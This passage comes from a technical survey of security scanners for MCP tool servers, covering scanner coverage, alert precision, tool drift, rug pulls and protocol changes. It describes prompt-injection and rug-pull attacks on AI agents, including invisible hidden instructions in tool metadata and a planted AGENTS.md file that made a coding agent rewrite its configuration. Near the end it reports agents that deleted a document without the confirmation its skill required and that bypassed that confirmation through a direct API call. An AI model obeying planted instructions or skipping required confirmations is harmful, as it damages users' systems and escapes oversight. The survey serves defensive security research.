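ToFu's fault rates depend on which of these denominators is used. The 343 faulty tools are a tenth of the 3,405 tools, but about 23% of the roughly 1,500 that a full run executed. The 23% is approximate because the 343 come from several runs combined. The 118 faulty servers are 43% of the 273, but 24% of the 482 that listed their tools. The 43% could be too high, because the 273 include only servers that returned a success for at least one hostile input, which leaves out any that correctly refused them all.

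Running ToFu for longer would add little code coverage (the amount of code that the tests run). On the 34 servers that had a 24-hour run, 73% of tools reached 90% of their final coverage within the first minute. The other analysers in the comparison flagged 88 servers on which ToFu had no verified bug. On about 63% of those, ToFu never reached the tool's own logic because the server failed to start, hung, or rejected every input at a login or format check.

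mcp-sitecore-server, which connects to a system for managing websites, shows how misleading a count of executed tools can be. ToFu called all 123 of its tools, but only one ever returned a success. The rest failed at login. On google_workspace_mcp, too, only one tool worked, because the test machine had no Google account.

*MCP-SandboxScan* reports similar losses among 100 popular MCP repositories. The scanner found something to run in 91 of them and completed a basic scan of 35. Of the other 56, 19 didn't build, 31 didn't start properly, and 6 failed during a call or timed out. The scanner completed scans of 28 of the 42 dedicated MCP servers, but only 7 of the 49 projects that included some MCP code.

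A second, deeper scan succeeded on 33 of the 35. The scanner planted unique markers in files, settings and arguments, then looked for them in text that a model would read. It found them there in 12 repositories. Some of these cases are harmless, such as an error message that repeats an invalid project name. The scanner skipped tools whose names or descriptions suggested deleting, writing or running something. This is sensible on a tester's machine, but it excludes many of the tools most worth testing.

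More work on setup can improve reach considerably. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) used a team of LLM agents to build each server, diagnose failures and repair them. Their collection, MCPZoo, has 64,611 unique servers, of which more than 37,288 (58%) can be run and tested. A preliminary release, *MCPZoo* (2025), had 14,206 runnable servers among 90,146 collected. The two releases may count distinct servers differently, but the number of runnable servers more than doubled in seven months. For a scanner like ToFu, better setup would probably increase reach more than longer runs would.

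### Nine servers with known flaws

Running a scanner on servers with known flaws is one way to measure what it misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) does this with its scanner, mcp-sec-audit, on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The scanner's static part searches code and descriptions for suspicious patterns, while its dynamic part runs the server in a container, sends hostile arguments and records operating system activity such as new processes, opened files and network connections.

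The dynamic part detected all nine servers. The static part detected only the two written in Python, because the other seven were written in JavaScript, which it can't read. The difference therefore shows the effect of not supporting a language, and is little evidence about static analysis in general. The seven unread servers also got a static risk score of 0.0, the best possible score, when they should have been marked "not tested".

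The dynamic result is also weaker than it looks. Five servers with different problems, including outdated packages, a misleading name and hidden instructions, all scored 60.7 out of 100. The scanner detects abilities such as running commands or opening files, so it probably responded to behaviour that the five had in common. To show that it had found a flaw, it would have to identify the specific problem, such as the outdated package or the hidden instruction. The test also included no harmless servers, which might have scored 60.7 as well.

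Huang and colleagues also tried the static part on 491 poisoned tools from the MCPTox benchmark, and it flagged 367, or 75%. They describe this as 100% detection of tools whose metadata contained explicit signs of a risky ability. But the 124 tools it missed had no such signs, and an attacker would try to write a description like theirs.

Scanners' results on test sets like these depend heavily on what the sets contain. Mcp-scan's low score on the 120 malicious servers that Zhao and colleagues built is one example.

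### How many alerts are real?

Chen and colleagues also studied how reliable existing scanners are. The scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but when people checked a sample of the alerts, fewer than half were correct. Results were also inconsistent across scanners.

The 96.89% is a share of servers, but the manual check was of individual alerts. One server can have many alerts, so the check doesn't show that about half of the servers are safe. If each alert had a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, a server with five alerts would have a 97% chance of at least one real problem. A more practical objection is that a label that applies to nearly every server can't help anyone choose between them.

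*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a check that the developers of a different scanner ran before using it for a survey. One person labelled 294 alerts, 42 from each of seven classes, and judged 56% correct, counting undecidable cases as false alarms. Because classes that are rare in practice counted as much as common ones, the scanner's precision in everyday use could be higher or lower.

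The security company Trend Micro found a much lower rate when it used LLMs to read source code. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, describe a sweep of more than 19,000 open-source MCP repositories. It never ran the servers, and it reduced the alerts in several steps:

| Step | Alerts |
|---|---|
| An agent based on Google's Gemini searches all the code | 17,558 |
| The same model reviews its own alerts critically | just over 15,000 |
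| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the sample | 438 |
| The researchers check those by hand | 93 |

The model removed fairly few alerts when it reviewed its own work, while a different model rejected 81% of the sample. Even then, only 21% of the remaining alerts were real. The confirmed flaws were mostly SQL injection (26%), remote code execution (22.5%) and path traversal (19%).

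The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled alerts. Oliveira and Fiser apply that percentage to 19,000 repositories and estimate about 770 exploitable flaws, which they also express as about 4% of repositories. But 4.1% is a rate per alert, and applying it to the 15,000 or so alerts that the sample came from gives about 610 flaws. The number of affected repositories should be lower still, because one repository can have several flaws, and the 93 confirmed ones appear to come from 68 repositories.

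The total of 610 flaws could be too low, because nobody checked the 1,849 alerts that the second agent rejected. If that agent recognised only 60% of the real flaws, the worst case that Oliveira and Fiser consider, the total would rise to about 1,000, not counting any flaws that the first agent never flagged.

### Six analysers on the same servers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the 273 servers they had tested with ToFu. ToolFuzz has an LLM agent use a tool according to its documentation and looks for failures. CodeQL, a general code analyser, searches for known kinds of weakness. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the tools one at a time. The other two were VIPER-MCP and Cisco's MCP Scanner.

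| Analyser | Servers flagged | Of these, also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 |
| ToFu | 118 | |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, static stage | 48 | 36 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 46 | 23 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed by its agent | 11 | 7 |

At least one analyser flagged 206 of the 273 servers. The table isn't a ranking, partly because a manual check cut ToFu's figure from 147 to 118, while most of the other figures are unchecked alerts.

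The analysers disagree mainly because they measure different things. ToolFuzz reports tools that an agent can't use correctly, but those tools may be secure. CodeQL raised 59 alerts on google_workspace_mcp, but most of the rules behind them concern general coding habits, such as writing sensitive values to a log, rather than what a hostile argument can do. Cisco's text patterns match words that suggest a powerful ability, so they flag a tool called run-powershell-script whether or not it checks its input.

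Analysers that look for the same flaw can disagree because they test for it differently. On directus-mcp, VIPER-MCP's static stage traced a web address from an argument to a network request. Its agent then called the tool with an ordinary public address, which did not confirm the flaw. ToFu sent hostile addresses directly and found server-side request forgery (SSRF). On memory-bank-mcp, both analysers found path traversal.

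The same scanner can give very different results in different modes. Cisco's scanner flagged 46 servers when Ananto and colleagues used all three of its methods, and its text patterns alone accounted for 29. Zha and colleagues ran only the method that compares a tool's code with its description, on a different set of 100 servers. It produced two findings, both false. A scan report should therefore record the scanner's version and settings as well as its name.

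### Estimating what every scanner missed

Zha and colleagues compared five analysers, including their own SCAN-MCP, and applied the same manual check to all of them. These are the results for flaws in single tools:

| Analyser | Reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 130 | 105 | 81% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| An LLM given the raw code | 118 | 58 | 49% |
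| Semgrep, which matches rules against code | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |

An unconfirmed report may still be true. Some of SCAN-MCP's unconfirmed reports involved servers that needed a login or storage service the analysts didn't have.

SCAN-MCP found the most flaws but missed many that others found. It found only 27 of AI-Infra-Guard's 70 confirmed flaws and 14 of the plain LLM's 58. SCAN-MCP's 105 flaws in single tools, plus the 44 that the LLM found and SCAN-MCP missed, make at least 149 across the 100 servers. SCAN-MCP therefore detected at most 70% of the known flaws in single tools.

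Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two scanners confirm *a* and *b* flaws, and *m* of those are the same, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *ab* / *m*

The formula assumes that the scanners work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Pairing SCAN-MCP's 105 confirmed flaws with those of each of the others gives:

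| Paired with | Confirmed by the other analyser | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 | 22 | 129 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 | 27 | 272 |
| An LLM given the raw code | 58 | 14 | 435 |

The estimates can't all be right, and the lowest is below the 149 flaws already known. Semgrep and SCAN-MCP probably favour the same easily recognised flaws, which makes their overlap large and the estimated total too small. The LLM may look for different kinds, which would make the overlap small and the estimated total too large. *Same Name, Different Server* likewise argues that a scanner's recall across all servers can't be determined, because nobody knows how many flaws exist. A team can still measure recall on a set of flaws it has planted itself.

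### Is a tool that runs commands a vulnerability?

Some disagreements are about what counts as a flaw. ToFu reported nothing on four of the 11 servers where VIPER-MCP's agent confirmed an exploit, and all four tools involved were meant to run code or commands that the caller supplied. One was applescript_execute, which runs scripts on a Mac. VIPER-MCP's agent used it to print the machine's password file, and an LLM judge accepted this as an exploit. ToFu had called the same tool successfully more than 2,000 times without an alert, because its checks don't treat a script as hostile when the argument is supposed to contain one.

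Ananto and colleagues argue that a tool doing its documented job has not violated anything. Sun and colleagues agree in principle, since they exclude command-running tools from their own count. The dispute is about how the automatic judge applied that rule, as its verdicts seem to rest too much on the call's effect and too little on the tool's purpose. These four cases don't show that any of the 106 flaws in Sun and colleagues' own study is just a tool doing its documented job, but they are a good reason to have a person check the tool's purpose, as Ananto and colleagues did.

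There is a reasonable argument for raising an alert even when a tool is meant to run commands. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page gains the same control of the machine as they would through a developer's mistake, and a user who installs the tool may not have thought about that. But the developer has nothing to repair, since running commands is the tool's purpose, and a scanner that reports every such tool as broken will make the alerts that somebody can fix harder to find.

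Scan reports are probably most useful when they list flaws in a tool's code separately from the application's risk. If the shop gave its customer assistant a tool for running Python, the tool's code might pass every test, but the application would still be unsafe because any customer could try to get the assistant to run code on the shop's server. The shop would have to remove or isolate the tool. The same tool might be acceptable for a developer who uses it in a sandbox with no private data.

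A command tool can also have an ordinary flaw if it fails to enforce its own limits. For example, the execute_command tool described by Zha and colleagues runs forbidden commands if they are in a script. ToFu checks for tools whose list of forbidden commands can be evaded.

Oliveira and Fiser made similar judgements in Trend Micro's manual review. They didn't count missing authentication as a vulnerability, because most MCP servers lack it. They told the second agent to ignore it too, but the agent didn't follow the instruction in 17% of instances. Oliveira and Fiser also dismissed 56% of the 438 alerts as irrelevant in context. One was for an SQL injection that let a caller change a database, which the server already allowed. Others concerned local servers, where an attacker who could contact the server directly would already have serious access to the machine.

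That last reason is sound for direct calls but weaker for calls through a model. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can only influence what the model reads, and such an attacker can still reach a flaw in a local server. Oliveira and Fiser acknowledge a related danger, in which an attacker takes over the service between an application and its model and sends back malicious tool calls. Their 93 confirmed flaws may therefore leave out some that Sun and colleagues would count.

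### What static analysis finds that running the tools doesn't

Some flaws are visible in the code but leave nothing for a dynamic scanner to observe. A server's settings may let any website send it requests from a visitor's browser, yet each tool call looks normal. A filter may use a faulty pattern that fails only on inputs the fuzzer never tries. A file tool may check a path a moment before opening it, which lets an attacker swap the file in between. Ananto and colleagues found problems like these on about a fifth of the servers that only static analysers had flagged.

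Static analysis also works on servers that the tester can't run. On mcp-sitecore-server, where ToFu got past the login with only one tool, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged seven. Four put an item's ID into a web address without making it safe, and two fetched an address that the caller supplied. Nobody has confirmed these findings by running the tools, but ToFu couldn't have detected them without a working Sitecore system. *MCP-SandboxScan* recovered the tools of 35 repositories by running them and those of another 36 by reading their code. Of the 1,127 tools it had information on, 886 had at least one ability that could affect security.

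Scans that read code also miss some tools. SCAN-MCP left out 9,654 of the 90,200 tools it discovered, about 11%, because it couldn't link them to their code. Its reach of about 89% is still far higher than ToFu's 6%, although the two studies used different collections.

A static alert can also help a team decide which obstacle to remove first. Suppose the shop's refund_order tool fails in every test because the test copy has no account with the payment company. If a code analyser reports that the tool uses a customer's bank details without checking them, the shop has a good reason to pay for a test account. Until the shop runs the tool with that account, the record for refund_order should contain the static alert and "not reached" for both kinds of call.

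## Why does coverage lapse as tools change, and what keeps it current?

Suppose the shop's testers work through all 32 test points on Monday, and on Tuesday the developers add track_parcel. The assistant now has 44 test points, so coverage drops to 73% even though the four old tools haven't changed.

Coverage can also lapse even when no new tool is added. A test result applies to a specific version of a tool, its permissions and the model that chooses when to call it, and any of these can change while the tool's name stays the same.

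### How fast do tools change?

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) collected 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers and compared each server's first tools with those in its latest version. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, so fewer than half were unchanged. The average server also gained tools over successive versions, and the tools gained arguments and longer descriptions, so the number of test points grew. These figures don't give a weekly rate of change, because they compare the first and latest versions regardless of the time between them.

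Remote servers also disappear. Liu and colleagues checked servers from 1,869 repositories on the hosting platform Smithery once a week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. (They summarise this as 20.7% of servers being unavailable, but that is the fall in percentage points, and 48% weren't working by the end.) Padilla found a much faster loss. Of the 464 servers that Petrel, the discovery program, confirmed on July 21, 2026, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later.

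The rates differ partly because the two studies covered different kinds of servers. Smithery lists services that somebody registered for others to use, while a search of the whole internet also finds previews of unfinished websites, automated test runs and developers' laptops. They also counted losses differently. Liu and colleagues measured the share of a fixed list that worked each week, so a server that recovered counted as working again. Padilla compared only two runs, so a server that was restarting during the second one counted as gone.

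Neither rate should be extrapolated. The short-lived servers probably disappear first and leave steadier ones behind. If 41.6% of servers kept vanishing every three days, fewer than one in a million would last twelve weeks. The Smithery figures amount to a net loss of about 3% of working servers per week, but they come from one platform and don't cover a company's private servers.

The servers that Padilla rated critical were less likely to disappear. Of those 41 servers, 9 (22%) were missing on July 24, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Padilla guesses that this is because the most dangerous servers support agents in regular use. With only 41 servers, the true rate for critical servers could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 37%. A missing server hasn't necessarily been repaired, since the same code can reappear at a new address. If a rescan can't contact a server, its earlier findings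 should stay open.

### What each kind of change breaks

A change can affect far more of a scan than the tool in which it occurs:

| Change | Example in the shop | What the old scan no longer covers | Does a tool's definition change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | track_parcel | 12 new test points | yes, the list has a new entry |
| Altered argument | "path" becomes "file" in read_attachment | every saved call to that tool | yes |
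| Altered description | search_orders gains a sentence about when to use it | tests through the model | yes |
| New code | fetch_page starts to follow redirects | all tests that run fetch_page | no |
| New permissions | the database account can now delete records | the damage an attack could do | no |
| New model | the shop switches to another model | 26 of the 32 test points | no |

A change to a tool's arguments can make scan results look better than they should. If the scanner still calls read_attachment with an argument's old name, the server rejects every call, and an oracle that doesn't check for such errors may record them as successful defences. The baseline call would reveal the problem.

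Sometimes the scanner's call still works but has a different effect. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. If a call to create a code repository contains only a name, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. Microsoft's MCP server for Azure changed similarly. When a call doesn't mention public network access, one test release requests it and the next doesn't.

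In both cases the newer version is safer, but an operator who rolls back restores the old default. An application can also prepare a call using the new definition and send it to a server that still runs the old code. A scan that tested only the newer version wouldn't cover either situation.

The definitions of the GitHub and Azure tools changed along with their defaults, so a careful comparison of the definitions would have caught both changes. But *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* also identifies two releases of a reference server for Git, the version-control system, that can treat the same call differently even though the relevant definition is identical.

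A tool's behavior can change even when its server's version number doesn't. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly sent the same calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools returned different results from the original ones in every replay, although each server still reported its original version. A tool that passes requests to an outside service can behave differently whenever that service changes.

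Switching models makes 26 of the shop's test points out of date, because only the six direct calls work without a model. Liu and colleagues offer evidence that results from one model don't carry over to another. They had an LLM make realistic changes to 123 servers and gave agents the same tasks before and after five rounds of changes. Task completion scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4, 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three models also scored lower with 50 older versions of real servers than with the current versions, by 12.3%, 11.7% and 4.1% respectively.

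In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. Originally, it asked the ticket tool for trains between the two cities and got all of them. After a change to one argument's description, it looked up station codes first and searched only one pair of stations. The same shift in behaviour could make a prompt reach a vulnerable tool that it never reached before, although this example involved no attack.

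Adding a tool lowered the scores by almost a point on a ten-point scale, more than any other kind of change, while removing one had little effect. This suggests that adding track_parcel could change how the model uses the shop's other four tools, so the testers should repeat some of the old tests through the model as well as running the 12 new ones.

### Rug pulls

In a rug pull, a tool's owner, or someone who has taken control of the tool, makes it malicious after it has passed review. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several forms. An attacker can replace the tool's description, add a backdoor to its code while leaving its definition unchanged, redirect it to another server, or compromise a software library it uses. The attacker can also make many small changes, none of which looks alarming alone.

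*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reproduces the first form with a real MCP client. The user approved a harmless description of a tool that lists a folder's contents. When the client requested the tool list again in the same session, the server sent a different description, and nothing in the protocol signalled the change. The researchers also hid instructions in invisible characters, which the model receives but the user's approval screen doesn't show, so asking the user to approve the new description wouldn't help.

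Approval can fail in the same way for a whole server. Forkast, a news site, describes a flaw in Cursor (CVE-2025-54136) in which an attacker adds a harmless MCP configuration to a shared project, waits for the user to approve it, and then replaces it with a malicious one.

Padilla's scanner, Corvus, tests for rug pulls. It requests the list of tools and records each tool's name and a hash of its schema. The hash is a short value computed from the schema's text, and almost any edit to the text changes it. Corvus then requests the list again, either 30 seconds later or after calling one of the tools. If the names or hashes differ and the server hasn't sent a notice that its list changed, Corvus reports a rug pull.

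This test can catch a server that changes its tools quickly or in response to a call, but not one that changes them a week later. A malicious server can also avoid the alarm by sending the notice, since Corvus then treats the change as announced. Because the test compares names and schemas, it may miss a server that rewrites only the description, which is where poisoned instructions usually go.

A safer test would keep a full copy of the approved tool definitions, including their descriptions, and compare every later list with that copy. Any difference would need a new review, whether or not the server announced it.

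### What MCP's July 2026 revision changed

Changes to the protocol can stop a scanner from reaching tools that haven't changed. Petrel, Corvus and ZAP all begin with MCP's opening handshake, a request named `initialize`. The July 28, 2026 revision of MCP removes that handshake, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Servers must also answer a new request, `server/discover`, with their identity, capabilities and supported versions, but a client may call a tool without sending that request first.

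Servers can support the old versions, the new one or both. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), the outcome depends on both sides:

| Scanner supports | Old-only server | New-only server | Server that supports both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old handshake only | works | fails | works, under the old rules |
| New revision only | fails | works | works |
| Both | works | works | works |

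An older scanner therefore misses every tool on a server that supports only the new version. If the server is remote, it rejects the handshake with the error "400 Bad Request". Petrel would leave such a server out of its results, so anybody who repeats Padilla's survey with the same program could mistake upgraded servers for ones that have vanished. The original figures are unaffected because the last run took place four days before the revision.

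When a server that supports only the new protocol rejects the handshake, the new specification recommends that the server list the versions it supports. A scanner could use that message to record "unsupported protocol version" instead of "no server found". The scanner still couldn't test the tools, but its operator would know that they exist.

Servers that support both protocol versions create a less obvious gap. When a client opens with the old handshake, the server handles the whole session under the old rules. An older scanner can therefore reach every tool on such a server and report 100% coverage without running the code that handles new-style requests, so it would miss any flaw in that code.

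Updating a scanner's software library may not be enough to keep its coverage current. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, a guide to the official TypeScript library, explains that the client still uses the old handshake by default. The scanner's developers have to select "auto" mode, which tries `server/discover` first and falls back to the handshake if the server is old.

The revision also gives scanners new things to test:

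- Handles: the protocol no longer keeps sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls can issue a handle, such as a shopping basket's ID, that the model passes back as an argument. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who can read or insert a handle may be able to use it, so the tester should try one customer's handle from another customer's account.
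- Requests for more input: these now arrive as the reply to a call, and the client repeats the call with the answer. A scanner that treats the first reply as a success may never reach the sink.
- More complex schemas: argument schemas can now use any keyword in the current version of JSON Schema. A scanner that understands only simple types may fail to write a valid call.

Kale also points to MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server supply web pages for the LLM application to display. The reflected-output bugs ToFu found could matter more in such an application, although a frame with restricted permissions limits the damage.

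### Skills, web pages and instruction files

Some newer formats for extending an agent have no list of tools for a scanner to request. With a skill, for example, the agent loads only the name and description at startup, then loads the full instructions and any scripts when a user's request seems to need them. A scanner that checks only what the agent loads at startup would miss most of the skill.

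Skills can also fail without an attacker. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) tested whether agents follow the safety rules written in the skills they use. One skill, for the document service Coda, requires explicit confirmation "in interactive mode" before the agent deletes anything. When a user asked the agent to delete a document, the agent treated the session as non-interactive and deleted it without asking. In another test, the skill told the agent to publish with a command that didn't exist. The agent sent a request directly to Coda's web API instead, bypassing the confirmation that the skill required.

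The SEFZ fuzzer turns each written rule into a forbidden sequence of events. For the deletion rule, that sequence is a user's request that leads to a deletion with no confirmation in between. SEFZ writes ordinary requests, runs each one several times in a sandbox, records what the agent does and checks the record for the sequence. If a request brings the agent close to breaking the rule, SEFZ uses it to guide the next ones. Testing a skill takes about 11 minutes on average.

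SEFZ found that 120 of 402 skills (29.9%) from the marketplace for the OpenClaw personal assistant broke at least one of their own rules. Of the violations, 26 were exploitable and previously unknown. The 29.9% figure is a poor measure of how many skills are dangerous, because a skill with no written rules would pass. A skill's result could also change without any edit to the skill, because a new model might interpret a term like "interactive mode" differently.

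WebMCP tools belong to a web page, so a scanner has to open each page in a browser to find them. If a page changes after login, the scanner has to repeat this for each kind of user. The site's owner can change the tools by editing the page, and visitors have no package version to pin.

An agent's set of tools can change because of a file that nobody remembers adding. On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious package. The company traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Codex reads and follows a file of that name when it starts work in a folder. This file looked like ordinary engineering notes but made the agent rewrite its configuration, which could let an attacker install malware or take over the user's account. Coding agents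 commonly list their MCP servers in the same configuration, so a similar instruction could also add a server that no scan has covered.

Forever Security blocked the package before any of its code ran. It later ran the same file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine, where the attack worked from start to finish. It also reproduced the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company showed that a web page can put such a file in the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything, but nobody knows how this one got there. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, and its estimate that about half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder applies only to those customers.

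A scanner should compare the agent's configuration and instruction files with the copies from the last scan, and treat any unexplained new server as untested.

### What pins, hashes and notices can catch

The simplest way to keep a scan current is to stop the tools from changing. A developer can pin a server, which means installing one exact version and refusing updates until somebody has tested them. This works well for a package that runs on the developer's own machines. But it can't stop a remote service from changing, and the seven tools in the *ProbeID* test changed while every version number stayed the same. Pinning also keeps old flaws and defaults, so a team that pinned GitHub's server at version 1.3.0 would still create public repositories by default.

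A hash of each tool's definition can detect many of the changes that a pin can't prevent. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, lists this kind of tool pinning among the features of mcp-scan. The check takes little enough compute to run daily or before every session. It should cover the name, description, argument schema and annotations, and sort the tools first so that a change of order doesn't trigger an alert. The July revision helps by recommending that servers list their tools in a consistent order.

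But a hash of the definition doesn't detect changes to the tool's code. If the shop's fetch_page starts to follow redirects, an attacker's web page may be able to redirect it to an internal address, even though the definition is unchanged. The shop can also hash the program files and the libraries they depend on for its own server, but not for a server that another company runs.

A scanner can send the remote tool a fixed set of harmless calls and compare the answers with earlier ones. *ProbeID* tests this idea as a check before use, and the check accepted 55 tools and refused 4. Such calls can reveal changes in behaviour that a pin or a hash would miss, but only if the changes affect those particular calls. A backdoor that responds to one secret phrase would therefore pass.

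They can also raise false alarms. In the same study, a tool that lists the folders it may open gave a different answer on day 69 because the researchers' machine had changed. Search tools return new results as their data grows. A different answer is therefore a reason to retest the tool, but only weak evidence that something is wrong with it.

Relying on servers to announce changes to their tool lists may be simpler, but Model Context Protocol's proposal on cached lists doesn't guarantee an announcement. It says that a server that has offered to send change notices "should" send one when its tools change, which in the specification's language is a recommendation. An honest server may fail to send the notice by mistake, and a malicious one has no reason to send it. Each list also comes with a lifetime, which is how long clients may reuse it, but this is only an estimate, and the server may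 change its tools sooner.

Since the July revision, a client must also open a special stream (`subscriptions/listen`) to receive these notices. A scanner that hasn't opened the stream would miss every notice, and a rug-pull test like Corvus's would then report announced changes as secret ones. Cached lists can hide real changes. If the scanner's library reuses the first list when the scanner asks for a second, the scanner compares the list with itself and finds no change. The scanner should request a fresh copy each time.

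Checking a public registry catches even less. *Same Name, Different Server* collected all 72,606 version records, covering 21,643 servers, in the public MCP registry in August 2026. None of the records contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. About 73% named a package and 36% gave a remote server's address. A new version in the registry is a good reason to run a scan, but an unchanged record doesn't show that the tools are the same.

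A gateway between the LLM application and its servers can refuse calls to any tool that isn't on an allowlist. If track_parcel isn't on the shop's list, the assistant can't use it until somebody has tested and approved it. The new tool still lowers coverage, but customers can't reach it through the assistant while it is untested. The July revision of Model Context Protocol makes such a gateway easier to build by requiring remote requests to give the method and tool name in their headers, which the gateway can read without opening the rest of the message.

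An allowlist of names can't detect changes to an approved tool, so the gateway should store each tool's hash along with its name. It also has to check every request, as Kale stresses, because there is no longer a session to approve at the start. The tester should send a request with one tool's name in the header and another's in the body to check that the server rejects it. Local servers don't use these headers, so the gateway needs another way to control them.

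### How often should a scanner rescan?

When a check detects a change, the scanner can retest only what the change affects. If the code of fetch_page changes, the scanner retests 9 of the shop's 32 test points: the tool's argument on both routes, its output, and the six pairs that include it. But some changes escape every check, so the shop also needs to rescan everything at regular intervals.

The right interval depends on how often the tools change. Suppose each tool has a constant chance of changing, at a rate of *r* per week. The probability that it has changed within *t* weeks of its last scan is 1 − e^(−*rt*). If the shop rescans every *T* weeks, the average of this probability over the whole interval gives the average share of tools whose results are stale:

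1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

With *r* = 0.05, meaning that about 5% of the tools change per week, the results are:

| Time between scans | Average stale share | Stale share just before the next scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1 week | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 4 weeks | 9.4% | 18.1% |
| 13 weeks | 26.5% | 47.8% |

For short intervals, the average is close to *rT*/2, so scanning twice as often roughly halves it. A stale result may still be correct, since the tool may have changed in ways that don't matter to an attacker, but confirming that requires another test.

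Pairs of tools go stale faster because a change to either tool is enough. If tools change independently, the rate for a pair is 2*r*. At *r* = 0.05 and four weeks between scans, an average of 17.6% of pairs are stale, compared with 9.4% of single tools. A change of model is worse still because it affects every test that runs through the model. The formula doesn't cover model changes, so the team should schedule those tests whenever it changes the model.

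The 5% is an assumption, and neither study of changing servers provides a better number. A team can estimate its own rate from its hashes. If 20 of 100 tools have changed after four weeks, then e^(−4*r*) = 0.8, and *r* is about 0.056. This estimate leaves out changes in code and permissions, so the true rate is probably higher.

Tools also change at different rates. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days and found that rescanning only the ones that have changed most often misses too much. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text that somebody reviewed and regularly sweeping everything. The study covers only registry descriptions, but the same reasoning applies to live tools. A tool that has been stable for a year can still change tomorrow, and an attacker planning a rug pull may deliberately leave it unchanged for a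 long time.

Frequent checks for changes make full scans less urgent. If daily hashes and a few fixed calls caught four out of five changes promptly, only 1% of the tools would change unnoticed each week, and a full scan every four weeks would leave about 2% of the tools stale on average. The shop could still scan send_email and the pairs that end in it every week.
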